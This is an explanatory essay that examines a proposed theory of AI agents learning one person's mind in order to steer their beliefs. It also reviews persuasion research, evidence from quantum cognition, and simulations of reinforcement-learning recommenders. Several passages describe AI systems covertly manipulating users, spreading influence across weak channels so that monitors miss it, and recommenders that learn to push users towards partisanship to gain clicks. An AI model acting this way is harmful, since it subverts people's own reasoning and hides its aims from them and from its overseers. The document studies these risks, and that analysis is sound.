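# Steering a person's beliefs and preferences with AI-chosen media content, and what a model of their mind would add

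## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Recommenders, the AI systems that rank or select items for each user of a news app, shop or video site, already determine much of what people read and watch. Most are designed to increase clicks, purchases or viewing time. A similar system could instead be designed to change what a particular person believes or wants.

Suppose a commuter lives in a city that is debating a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. Every morning she opens a news app, where an AI system chooses the ten articles and videos at the top. The system's operator wants her to favour the charge. On Monday she gets a report on asthma near busy roads, and on Tuesday an interview with a shopkeeper in a city that already has a charge. The system records what she opened, how long she stayed and how she answered a one-question poll, and uses this to choose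 Wednesday's items. If the operator wanted to sell her an electric car instead, it could use the same method.

The system in this example is the agent and the commuter is its target. Content means anything a person ordinarily reads, watches or hears, such as news, advertisements, feed posts and chatbot answers. Steering means choosing a sequence of content to bring the target's beliefs or preferences to a particular state.

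### The claim

In *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics*, Bagley and Khoshnan (2025) argued that an agent would steer a person best if it first learned how that person's mind responds to content. Both belong to the Mathematical Medicine Group in Stanford University's department of neurosurgery. Most of their paper sets out a notation for how mental states change over time, with psychotherapy as a leading use. A short section near the end covers steering.

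Bagley and Khoshnan argue that advertisements and media programmes already shift political views, create a desire for products and gradually alter beliefs. They treat each of these as an input to a person's cognition, like a therapist's question. In their argument, an agent that had seen a person respond to enough inputs could estimate how inputs change that person, then choose existing items or generate new ones to move the person towards a chosen state. Such an agent, they write, "would merely need to learn how to engineer content". They stress that they mostly mean subtle effects, not brainwashing.

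The claim depends heavily on the word "merely". If advertising works, that shows content can influence people, but not that people differ much in how it influences them, that an agent could learn those differences from ordinary clicks and answers, or that a message built on them would beat the one that works best on average. Bagley and Khoshnan's examples, advertisements and media programmes, mostly deliver the same item to large audiences.

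Bagley and Khoshnan call what the agent learns the target's "private language": the parameters that describe how content changes one particular person's state of mind. The phrase comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it can mislead, because he used it for something he thought impossible. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises his argument, a sign tied only to one individual's inner states has no shared standard of correct use, so it is not a language. Bagley and Khoshnan's private language is not a language either, because it is a set of numbers. To use those numbers, the agent must be able to infer them, as an outsider, from the person's responses.

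The idea grew out of work on the security of brain implants. Bagley and Petritsch (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for the Problem of Security for Cognition in Neurotechnology*, distinguished attacks that read a person's mental state through such a device from attacks that alter it. To alter it, the attacker fits a model that links neural activity to mental states, then looks for the signal that brings the person closest to a target state while disturbing the brain as little as possible, to escape notice. The paper includes advertising and propaganda among an attacker's possible purposes, and social media as an existing source of data on people's minds. The later claim is close to this idea, with an article in place of the signal.

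Media content gives an attacker less control than an implant would, because the commuter can skip the article, while an implant's signal arrives whether or not the patient is paying attention. Bagley and Petritsch point out that an attacker with access to an implant could use brute force, driving the brain's reward circuits to make some stimulus feel good.

Bagley and Khoshnan report no experiment, and they name some of the gaps in their work. They assume that the target answers truthfully, and they leave deception for later work. They also say that researchers still need to find out how much and how fast a private language changes. Either gap could matter in the commuter's case. If she suspects the app and answers its poll at random, the agent learns nothing from her answers. A model fitted in January may also be wrong about her if her son develops asthma in March.

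### How much the agent knows

An agent could try to steer the commuter without knowing anything about her. Its operator tests fifty articles on a few thousand strangers, finds the one that raises support for the charge most on average, and shows this generic message to everybody. A method that uses knowledge about the commuter has to outperform the generic message to show that the knowledge helps.

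With group traits, the agent can do a bit more. It has a record that she is in her forties and drives in from the northern suburbs, so it picks the article that did best among people like that. A stated profile is more personal, because it holds what she has said about herself in a questionnaire, a sign-up form or a conversation, such as her job, her politics and what worries her about the city. The fullest kind of knowledge is a cognitive model of her, a fitted model that predicts how her state of mind and responses will change after each input. Bagley and Khoshnan's private language is the personal part of such a model.

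A profile might describe the commuter as a nurse who worries about her rent, but somebody still has to guess what will change her mind. A cognitive model would predict that. It might predict, for example, that after she has read two articles on asthma, a third will have no effect but a piece about faster buses will. To fit such a model, the agent needs evidence of her opinions changing. Clicks alone are not enough, because they record only what she opened, and she may not believe what she reads.

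Bagley and Petritsch described a similar scale for brain implants, with models of a broad population, a group of similar people, and a single individual. They expected attackers to move between these levels, for instance by starting broad and refining. Bagley and Khoshnan's agent also starts with what is typical of a population, then corrects its model as one person responds. Neither paper treats the stated profile as a separate level. It should be one, because experimenters use "personalised" for quite different things. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, suggest that differing definitions may explain some of the disagreement between studies of personalisation.

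Tailoring means changing a message to suit the person who gets it, while targeting means choosing who gets an unchanged message, for instance by buying ad space only in front of drivers who haven't made up their minds. An agent works in a closed loop when it uses the target's last response to choose its next input. The news app does this, and so does any chatbot, since it answers what the person has just typed. A chatbot can do this without a fitted cognitive model of anyone, so a persuasive chatbot is not by itself evidence for the claim about private languages.

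### Attitudes, and how to measure a change in one

*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of an object, such as how far a person favours or opposes a policy, a candidate or a product. In one common account it describes, a person rates the object on several points and gives some points more weight than others. The commuter might think that the charge would make the air cleaner but cost her money, and her attitude depends on which matters more to her. An agent can change that attitude by changing a belief, such as how much the charge would cut pollution. It can also leave all her beliefs alone and make pollution matter more to her than cost, which a week of accurate articles about asthma might do.

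A preference is what a person wants or would choose, such as the electric car over the diesel. Behaviour is what the person does, and Druckman notes that it does not always follow from an attitude. For example, the commuter could come to like the charge and still not bother to vote for it.

Suppose that her support rises over a month. The agent may have caused the rise, but so may a week of smog. To separate such causes, experimenters randomly assign some people to get the persuasive content and others to get something else. With enough people, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a gap at the end that is too big to be chance must come from the content. For example, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) gave one group a placebo video unrelated to the policy in question. They then asked everybody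 how far they agreed with the policy, on a five-point scale, and in one experiment they asked again five weeks later to see what had lasted. They also object to the popular shortcut of asking raters how persuasive a text seems, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose opinions of the congestion charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, average 50 with an SD of 25, and a month of chosen articles raises the average to 55. The effect is 5 points, or 0.2 SD. Other studies count supporters and report the change in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the same shift raises support from 50% to about 58%, a gain of 8 percentage points.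 For a policy that starts with 7% support, a shift of 0.2 SD adds only about 3 percentage points, because fewer people start just below the cutoff.

All these figures are averages, so they don't show how responses vary from person to person, which Bagley and Khoshnan's claim depends on. A gain of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The agent might gain a lot from telling people apart if different people respond to different messages, but it gains nothing if each message moves everybody about equally.

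An experimenter also can't observe a message's effect on one person, because each person either gets the message or doesn't, and nobody sees both outcomes for the same person at the same time. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of political researchers, concludes that individual effects can only be hypothesized or estimated with a model. Repeating the test on one person is of limited help. An agent that sends the commuter forty articles gets forty responses, but the articles she has already read may affect how she responds to each new one.

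### Receiving a message, then accepting it

Content has to reach people before it can change their minds. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as two steps, in which a person receives a political message and then accepts or rejects it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout on the theory, defines receiving a message as both being exposed to it and comprehending it.

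Attention to an issue can affect the two steps in opposite ways. In Zaller's model, people who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it, and people can resist a message only if they know enough to see that it clashes with their own leanings. So people who pay little attention may be easier to persuade but harder to reach. Zaller also allowed for two opposing flows of messages. This fits the commuter, who is unlikely to hear about the charge only from the app.

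William McGuire, a social psychologist, divided the process more finely, into twelve steps, and an attempt can fail at any of them. The Communication Initiative's list of the steps runs from exposure, attention and comprehension, through yielding to the message and remembering it, to acting on it.

Chen and colleagues argue that research on AI persuasion has mostly skipped the first of Zaller's steps. In a typical experiment, the participants have agreed to read the text or talk to the chatbot, so the experiment measures how many people accept a message once they have received it. Campaigns, however, spend heavily just to get people's attention. Suppose an article persuades one reader in ten, but only two in every hundred people who see the headline read it. The article then persuades two in every thousand people who see the headline. A better headline might double the number of readers,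 which would help as much as doubling the article's persuasiveness.

The news app can reach the commuter easily because she opens it by choice, though she can stop if the content becomes preachy. An advertiser has to buy the space, and a chatbot usually responds only after somebody types something to it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Bagley and Khoshnan call what their agent does manipulation, and they apply the word to everyday advertising too. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, as a harmful subset of persuasion. Persuasion in the widest sense is any deliberate and successful attempt to change somebody's mind through communication while leaving the person some freedom, a definition Druckman takes from the communication scholar O'Keefe. Rational persuasion is open about its goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person to weigh them. Manipulation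 bypasses the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and deception is a special case of it. Coercion is different because it takes options away.

Much recent work on AI emphasizes concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies the critical feature as a system pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

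Philosophers have no agreed test for whether the news app manipulates the commuter if every article in it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. If manipulation is hidden influence, the app manipulates her, because she doesn't know what the selection is for. If it is trickery, the answer depends on how the selection affects her state of mind. One trickery account includes causing someone to pay too much attention to the less relevant side of a choice, and forty articles on asthma with none on cost might do that. If manipulation is pressure, the app doesn't seem to manipulate her, since nobody is nagging her. The entry also raises the worry that choosing which accurate information to show someone could be manipulative.

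Advertising has divided philosophers and economists in the same way. John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". Robert Arrington answered that it very seldom manipulates anybody, and Michael Phillips argued that its critics vastly overestimate its power. So the comparison that Bagley and Khoshnan treat as clear is disputed.

An attitude scale can't show whether readers weighed good reasons or fell for a trick, because either could produce the same 5-point gain. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues in the AI's messages separately. They hold that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it subverts the target's own deliberation, and that its outcome is also harmful if it works and the change leaves the person worse off.

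### The questions for the evidence

An AI agent might be very persuasive while knowing nothing about the people it targets. Bagley and Khoshnan would then have good reason to worry, but private languages would have little role in the danger. Distinguishing this case from one in which private languages matter requires answering several questions.

1. How far does content move attitudes and preferences when nobody has fitted it to the person, and how long does the change last?
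2. Do people differ enough, and stably enough, for an agent to predict one person's next change of mind from that person's earlier responses?
3. How much do group traits add to the best generic message, a stated profile to group traits, and a cognitive model to a profile?
4. Does any gain survive outside the laboratory, where the agent must first get its content received and other people are arguing the opposite?
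5. Is an AI agent better at any of this than the advertisers, broadcasters and campaigns that do it now?

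## A mathematical theory of learning a person's mind and steering it

Bagley and Khoshnan set out their theory as a game in which one player, Wittgenstein, asks questions and another, Lion, answers them. Wittgenstein tries to work out from the answers how Lion's mind changes. A malicious player enters only later and uses the same knowledge to steer Lion's mind. In the congestion charge example, the news app asks the questions and the commuter is Lion.

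### A state of mind as a direction

The theory represents a state of mind using units called cogits. Bagley and Petritsch coined the word, after Descartes' "cogito ergo sum", for a mental counterpart of the qubit, the unit of information in a quantum computer. A cogit can stand for a belief, a preference, a memory or something subconscious, and a complicated belief may need several. Both papers use only the mathematics of quantum theory, in which probabilities come from the angles between directions, and state that this has nothing to do with quantum physics in the brain.

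For a single yes-or-no matter, the idea can be drawn as two axes at right angles, one for "favour" and one for "oppose", and an arrow of length 1 for the commuter's state of mind. The probability that she answers "favour" is the square of the cosine of the angle between her arrow and the "favour" axis. That probability is 1 when the arrow lies along the axis, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

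Bagley and Khoshnan write the state as a density matrix, ρ, which is a square table of numbers. For the commuter at 60 degrees, the diagonal holds the probabilities of her two answers, 0.25 and 0.75, and the other two entries are both 0.43. Those off-diagonal entries affect how much her probability changes when something moves her. For somebody the agent knows only to be either a firm supporter (25% likely) or a firm opponent (75% likely), the probability of "favour" is also 0.25, but the off-diagonal entries are zero. An article that turns the commuter's arrow 10 degrees towards "favour" raises her probability from 0.25 to 0.41. The same turn raises the second person's probability only to 0.27.

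Poll questions, articles and advertisements all count as "public language operators" in the theory. Each possible answer *a* to an operator has its own table, E, and the probability of that answer is

P(a) = Tr(E ρ),

which means multiplying the two tables and adding up the diagonal of the result. Physicists call this the Born rule. In the two-axis picture, it gives the squared cosine. The operators are public in the sense that the tables E are the same for everybody. People differ in their current state, and in how content changes that state.

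### Content as a random rotation

In the theory, content rotates a state from ρ to ρ′ = U ρ U†, where U is the rotation and U† is its reverse. The same article might turn the commuter's state further on a quiet Sunday than on a rushed Monday, so each item has a probability distribution over rotations, with parameters θ. For the asthma article, θ might be an average turn of 10 degrees with a spread of 3.

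The private language is the set of all these parameters, Θ = {θ₁, …, θ_N}, with one set for each of the N items. It describes how the commuter's current state changes. Two people who each answer "favour" a quarter of the time could turn in opposite directions when they read the same article, because their private languages can differ.

The collection grows quickly with the number of cogits. A rotation of one cogit has three free numbers. Ten cogits need a table with 1,024 rows, and a rotation of that table has more than a million free numbers. Bagley and Khoshnan assume that the distributions belong to some family with parameters an agent could estimate, but don't say which family.

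### Learning one person's parameters

The agent begins with a population prior, an estimate of how private languages vary, based on many other people. The prior describes how minds tend to change, but the agent treats the starting state of the commuter's mind as unknown.

If an operator builds the prior by questioning a language model instead of people to save money, the prior may lack the spread of opinion it needs to represent a population. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found that one small open-weight model gave nearly all-or-nothing answer probabilities for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 pairs when the prompt told it to answer as a survey respondent.

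The agent then works with the commuter herself. In each round, it picks an item, the item rotates her hidden state, and she gives an answer. For every combination of state and private language it still considers possible, the agent calculates what state the item would have put her in and how likely her answer would be from that state. It then uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of the combinations that predicted her answer well and lower the rest.

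The agent has to estimate the state and the private language together because one answer can have two explanations. Somebody who started at 60 degrees and turned 10 degrees towards "favour" is just as likely to say "favour" as somebody who started at 50 degrees and ignored the article.

To choose the next item, the agent calculates how much each one would reduce its uncertainty about Θ. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H, and the expected information gain of an item is

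EIG = H(Θ now) − average H(Θ after the answer).

The best item by this measure is the one on which the remaining candidates for her private language differ most. The agent plans only one step ahead, which Bagley and Khoshnan call a computational necessity because planning whole sequences of questions and answers would take too much calculation.

### How many answers the agent needs

Suppose the commuter starts at 60 degrees, the agent knows this, and people come in two types. The asthma article turns type A to 50 degrees, where the probability of "favour" is 0.413. It turns type B, who dislike being lectured, to 70 degrees, where the probability is 0.117. The agent doesn't know which type she is, so it starts from even odds.

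If she answers "favour", the probability that she is type A becomes 0.413 / (0.413 + 0.117), or 0.78. If she answers "oppose", it falls to 0.40. Before she answers, the agent's uncertainty about her type is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. It drops to 0.76 bits after "favour" but only to 0.97 bits after "oppose", which is nearly three times as likely. On average, her answer reduces the uncertainty by about 0.085 bits.

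So the agent learns little from one answer. To be 95% sure of her type, it needs odds of 19 to 1. Each answer multiplies the odds on her true type by about 1.33 on average if she is type A, and by about 1.24 if she is type B. The agent would therefore need about 10 answers for type A and 14 for type B, each following a new article that separates the types equally well.

That example favors the agent, because the article leaves the two types 30 percentage points apart. The information in each answer is roughly proportional to the square of this gap. If the article left type A at 27% and type B at 23%, the agent would need around 700 answers, or nearly two years of daily polls.

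The agent also needs more answers when there are more types of people. Ten independent yes-or-no differences between people produce 1,024 types, an uncertainty of 10 bits. If each answer provides 0.085 bits, the agent would need at least 118 answers. Better questions would reduce that number, but a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit, so the agent would still need at least 10.

Group traits may be an easier source of information. If 70% of drivers from the northern suburbs are type A, the commuter's postcode cuts the agent's uncertainty about her type by 0.12 bits, more than her first answer does.

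The theory assumes that the person answers honestly, and dishonest answers would slow the agent down. If she gives the opposite of her real answer one time in ten, and the agent knows this rate, the yield falls from 0.085 bits to 0.048.

### From learning to steering

Bagley and Khoshnan name the malicious version of the game after Ludwig Müller, a churchman who helped turn German religious belief into Nazi propaganda. The Müller player learns as the Wittgenstein player does, then looks for the sequence of inputs that brings the target closest to a goal state. To create new content, he would work out an ideal rotation and then produce an item that causes it. The paper describes this control problem in words and doesn't solve any cases of it.

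Bagley and Petritsch model the attacker of a brain implant as maximising closeness to the target state minus λ times the disturbance to normal brain activity. The number λ is how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. A news app could use the same formula, measuring the disturbance by how unusual the commuter's feed looks.

The example now also includes an article about faster buses that turns both types of reader to 52 degrees. The table shows the probability of "favour" under different plans when half the readers are of each type.

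| What the agent shows | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Asthma article to everybody | 41% | 12% | 27% |
| Asthma article to type A only | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Bus article to everybody | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Asthma article to type A, bus article to type B | 41% | 38% | 40% |

If the agent has only the asthma article, knowing each reader's type raises average support from 27% to 33%. If it also has the bus article, the same knowledge adds less than 2 percentage points, and getting it may take weeks of polling. The value of a private language therefore depends on how good the best generic message is. Bagley and Khoshnan don't make this comparison.

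Learning and steering can also conflict. The types respond differently to the asthma article, so showing it helps the agent learn which type she is. The bus article wins more support today but gives the agent no information about her type. An agent that wants to steer her well over a month has to decide how much early support to give up to learn her type.

The paper adds that an agent could hide its influence by spreading it over many channels, so that each signal is weak enough to pass for noise. In the two-axis picture, this doesn't reduce the total effect, because ten turns of 1 degree add up to one turn of 10 degrees. But weak signals are hard for the agent to learn from, since the target's answer barely changes after any one of them. The agent could easily measure only their combined effect. A defender could try to monitor the target's state of mind instead of the signals, but Bagley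 and Khoshnan point out that this invades the target's privacy and could give a malicious agent the data it needs.

The agent could also work through a social group, for example by persuading the commuter's colleagues and letting them persuade her, so that she never sees suspicious content. This requires a model of each person and a model of how the colleagues influence each other. The paper leaves open whether a group's state is anything more than the combination of its members' states.

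### Gaps in the equations

The theory has no data and no algorithm to do the learning. Bagley and Khoshnan leave the algorithm to a later paper and suggest that methods from quantum control theory could work. Neither that paper nor their planned work on deceptive targets seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Some of the difficulties can be seen without data. In their equations, an item rotates the target's state and the target then answers, but answering doesn't change the state. Suppose the app asks the commuter at 60 degrees whether she favours the charge, and asks again a second later. If the question doesn't rotate her state, her two answers are independent, each with a probability of 0.25 for "favour", so she would contradict herself 37.5% of the time. The authors recognise that "Are you hungry?" and "Do you feel hungry?" should not get opposite answers with high probability,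 but their equations don't prevent this.

Repeated content is also a problem. If an article turns type A's arrow by 10 degrees, six copies bring it onto the "favour" axis and a seventh pushes it past. Type B's arrow turns the other way and reaches full opposition after three copies. After twelve, it reaches the far end of the "favour" axis, and she answers "favour" with certainty. Adding randomness to the turns doesn't fix this, because both types then drift towards a one-half probability of answering "favour" after many copies.

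If the agent knows nothing about its target, Bagley and Khoshnan suggest starting from the maximally mixed state, a table with equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every rotation leaves that table unchanged, so if the agent took it as the commuter's actual state, no article could move her and no answer could reveal her private language. The agent has to read it as an average over the many definite states she might be in. Even then, the agent can't learn anything about her private language until her second answer.

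Extra cogits could fix much of this. The paper acknowledges that real mental changes wouldn't be pure rotations, and it adds "junk" cogits to represent the unmeasured rest of the mind. These could store her earlier answers or how often she has seen an article. But each one doubles the size of the state and roughly quadruples the free numbers in a rotation.

The same problem affects their assumption that the current state sums up everything relevant in the target's past. That is true by definition if the state contains the whole mind, but a usable model contains only a small part of it. If the model omits the commuter's memory of a toll road that failed ten years ago, her history will still help predict her answers after the agent has estimated her state.

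New content is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Each item has its own θ, and the commuter has never seen tomorrow's articles. To predict their effect, the agent needs a rule relating an article's features, such as topic and tone, to the rotation it will cause in her. The paper says that an agent would translate an ideal rotation into available stimuli, but doesn't explain how.

### Why Wittgenstein called a private language impossible

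In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argues against the idea of a language about purely inner sensations by imagining a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. Only the man's own impression could settle whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, so there is no difference between using "S" correctly and only seeming to.

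Philosophers disagree about how the argument works. Some think its point is that the diarist has no independent way to check his memory. Others see a more basic problem, which is that he never gave "S" a meaning he could remember rightly or wrongly. Saul Kripke connected the argument to a wider puzzle about following rules, and argued that talk of correctness makes sense only within a community.

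Whichever reading is right, the argument doesn't apply to Θ, because if the app is wrong about how asthma articles affect the commuter, her later answers will show the mistake. Bagley and Khoshnan even come close to Wittgenstein's position when they define cogits by the answers people give to public questions.

The lion fits the theory less well. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, and Bagley and Khoshnan use the lion as an example of a creature with a private language closed to humans. But on a common reading, the lion's talk would be public among lions, and humans wouldn't understand it because they don't share a lion's way of life.

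That reading raises doubts about the assumption that public questions mean the same to everybody. Suppose the app asks whether the charge is fair. The commuter thinks of nurses on night shifts, and another reader thinks of what taxpayers already spend on roads. If they answer differently after the same article, the agent will attribute the difference to the article's effect on them, when it came from how they understood the question. To allow for this, the agent would also need personal versions of the tables E, which would require still more answers to learn.

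### Evidence that judgments follow quantum probability

Bagley and Khoshnan use quantum probability because, they write, classical probability is "well-established to yield incorrect results" as a model of human thinking. The best-known evidence comes from how the order of survey questions affects people's answers.

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and asked half of them about Clinton first. Kang reports that 50% of respondents called Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% when first and 60% when second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%).

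Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer's model predicts this stability. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* represents it with one pair of axes for Clinton and another, at an angle to the first, for Gore. Answering a question moves the arrow that represents the person's state of mind onto the axis for that answer, and the next answer depends on that new position. If the two "yes" axes are 28 degrees apart, somebody who has just said yes to one man says no to the other with probability 0.22, and somebody who has just said no switches to yes with the same probability. The model therefore predicts that 22% of people give mismatched answers, whichever man comes first.

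The general prediction, that the share of mismatched answers is the same in both orders, is called the QQ equality, for "quantum question". It has no adjustable numbers, which makes it a demanding test, and success on such a test is rare in psychology. The prediction held closely in 72 data sets, according to Kang. Most were national surveys, and *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) puts their size at 651 to 3,006 people each.

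The simplest quantum models must also pass stricter tests. In the two-axis version, switching answers on the second question must be as likely after a yes as after a no. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives a set of such conditions and gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but violate these conditions. Models with more dimensions can avoid the conditions, but they need more parameters.

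Classical models can produce the QQ equality too. Kang proves that it holds exactly if people sometimes repeat their first answer and otherwise answer afresh. In that model, asking about a man second moves his rating towards the other man's by a fixed fraction of the gap between the ratings they get when asked about first. That gap was 18 points in the Clinton and Gore poll, so a repetition rate of 40% would shift each man's rating by about 7 points, close to the actual shifts of 7 and 8. But the model doesn't fit the wider data. Kang reports that Wang's team checked whether shifts across their data sets grew with the gap, and found almost no relation.

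Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, proposed a different classical account, in which people judge a probability by sampling memories and counting them, with some random miscounting. Answering one question makes certain memories easier to sample for the next. Their model produces order effects and the QQ equality, and also predicts patterns that the quantum model gets wrong. By the rules of probability, people's estimates for A and for B should add up to the same total as their estimates for both and for either. In one experiment, the average discrepancy was only 0.01. Other sums that should also balance were off by about 0.25, as expected from random miscounting.

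But their formula for order effects adds the same amount to whichever question comes second, so it can't explain a poll in which coming second helped Clinton and hurt Gore.

Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove more generally, in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, that a classical model with a hidden state can reproduce any data from a sequence of questions, provided that later questions don't affect earlier answers. For two yes-or-no questions, the model needs only three states: not yet asked, just said yes, and just said no. Order effects therefore rule out only classical models in which answering a question doesn't change the state of mind. The claim that classical probability gives incorrect results is true only of these models.

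One of their examples bears directly on private languages. It is a classical version of a model by Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov, also described in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025). Everyone starts with definite opinions and belongs to one of three types. Answering a question leaves a person's other opinion unchanged in the first type, makes it disagree with the answer in the second, and makes it agree in the third. The model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%, which isn't impressive because it has 11 free parameters and the poll supplies only 6 independent numbers. But the QQ equality holds whatever values the parameters take. A pattern that looks quantum in a whole population can therefore come from a mixture of people who each respond in a simple, fixed way.

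Standard quantum models also do not account well for memory. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, pointed out that people often repeat an answer even after answering another question in between. The standard model can't produce both this repetition and order effects, because answering the question in between moves the arrow off the first axis. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people on 12 sets of issues and concluded that the evidence supported the quantum prediction that answers would be less certain the second time. Busemeyer and colleagues note that some participants changed their answers and others repeated them. They compare models that add a memory of past answers, including one that divides people into those who think again and those who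 recall what they said.

Quantum models may still be more practical. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that their all-purpose classical model essentially stores the data it explains, while a quantum model might explain a large data set with a few parameters. To rule out classical models, researchers would have to ask people to make two separate judgments at once and find correlations between their answers that are too strong for any classical model. They would also have to show that the choice of question for one judgment doesn't affect the answer to the other. Earlier claims to have found such correlations didn't meet this condition.

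None of this evidence tests the part of the theory that steering depends on. In the order experiments, each respondent typically answers a pair of questions in one order, and researchers compare groups. Those comparisons can't show how far an article shifts a particular person's beliefs, or whether it would shift them as far next month. Bagley and Petritsch present the step from a few cogits to hundreds as a hypothesis. They also suppose that people will be easy to tell apart in so many dimensions, because two random states with 1,000 cogits almost never give similar measurements. But real people's beliefs aren't random, and two people with very different beliefs may still respond similarly to an article.

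### Steering without quantum probability

The plan to learn a person's mind and then steer it doesn't depend on the quantum part. It is a control problem with a hidden state. The agent can't see the commuter's state, but her answers give noisy evidence about it, and content changes it according to her personal parameters. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and parameters, updates these probabilities after each answer, and picks the content with the best expected result.

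The worked example shows this. The angles gave the probabilities 0.413 and 0.117, but the agent used only those probabilities to infer her type and calculate the information in her answer. Survey results of 41% for type A and 12% for type B would have led the agent to the same conclusions.

A classical model can also avoid the strange effects of repetition. Suppose the commuter's attitude is a number from 0 to 100, and each asthma article moves it a fifth of the remaining distance towards 80. If she starts at 40, she moves to 48, then to about 54, approaching 80 without passing it. The two numbers, a fifth and 80, describe how she responds to this kind of article. Somebody else might move a tenth of the way towards 30. Experimenters have already used learned models without quantum probability to steer people's choices in simple laboratory games.

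An agent's designer could choose between the two kinds of model by fitting both to the same people's past answers and checking which better predicts their next answers. The comparison should also include a model that treats everyone the same.

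## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change what users want

Bagley and Khoshnan's agent works toward a state of mind that somebody has chosen for the target. A recommender could also change people without anyone choosing how, because changed people click more. Computer scientists have studied this possibility mostly in simulations.

### Why a long horizon can reward influence

Many recommenders use reinforcement learning. The system picks an item, gets a numerical reward such as 1 for a click, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks the next item) to collect more reward. The designer decides how far ahead the system counts reward. A myopic system, as *MONA* (2025) defines it, maximises only the reward of its next action. A system with a longer horizon maximises the total over many steps, so it can give up a click today for several next week. Next week's clicks depend partly on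 what the user likes by then.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. The first such item scores −100, because Bob hates it. He then believes the theories, and each further item scores +100. Converting Bob doesn't increase total reward over one or two steps, but it does over three or more. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases in which one action changes a person permanently. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises total reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

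A short horizon removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the recommendations less, which loses clicks later. A myopic system ignores that loss and keeps choosing clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon would take it into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Platforms do use long-run rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for deeper sessions and for interests that are new to the user, and that live tests found gains in engagement and retention. The tests did not measure whether users' opinions changed.

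### User tampering

The best-known simulation is in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), which first circulated in 2021. The paper begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A recommendation affects the system's record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward. But the record doesn't show why the user clicked. Two students might click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photos. They will respond differently to an article on federal politics, so the diagram needs a hidden variable for the user's interests.

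The system can therefore earn reward by recommending what the user already likes, or by changing the user's hidden interests to get more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second strategy user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't change anyone's interests.

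Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets 1 point per click. The five simulated users range from "strong left" to "strong right". The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing items. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, or the reverse, their chance of clicking on items from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on a 2018 study in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more partisan.

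They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They chose the basic version because it provably approaches the best policy, while the neural-network version used in industry may not. The recommender's only inputs were how many items it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

With left-wing users, the trained policy mostly showed centrist and left-wing items for the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user each one was. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing items to these users, who were now more partisan. With right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with users who weren't in the training set.

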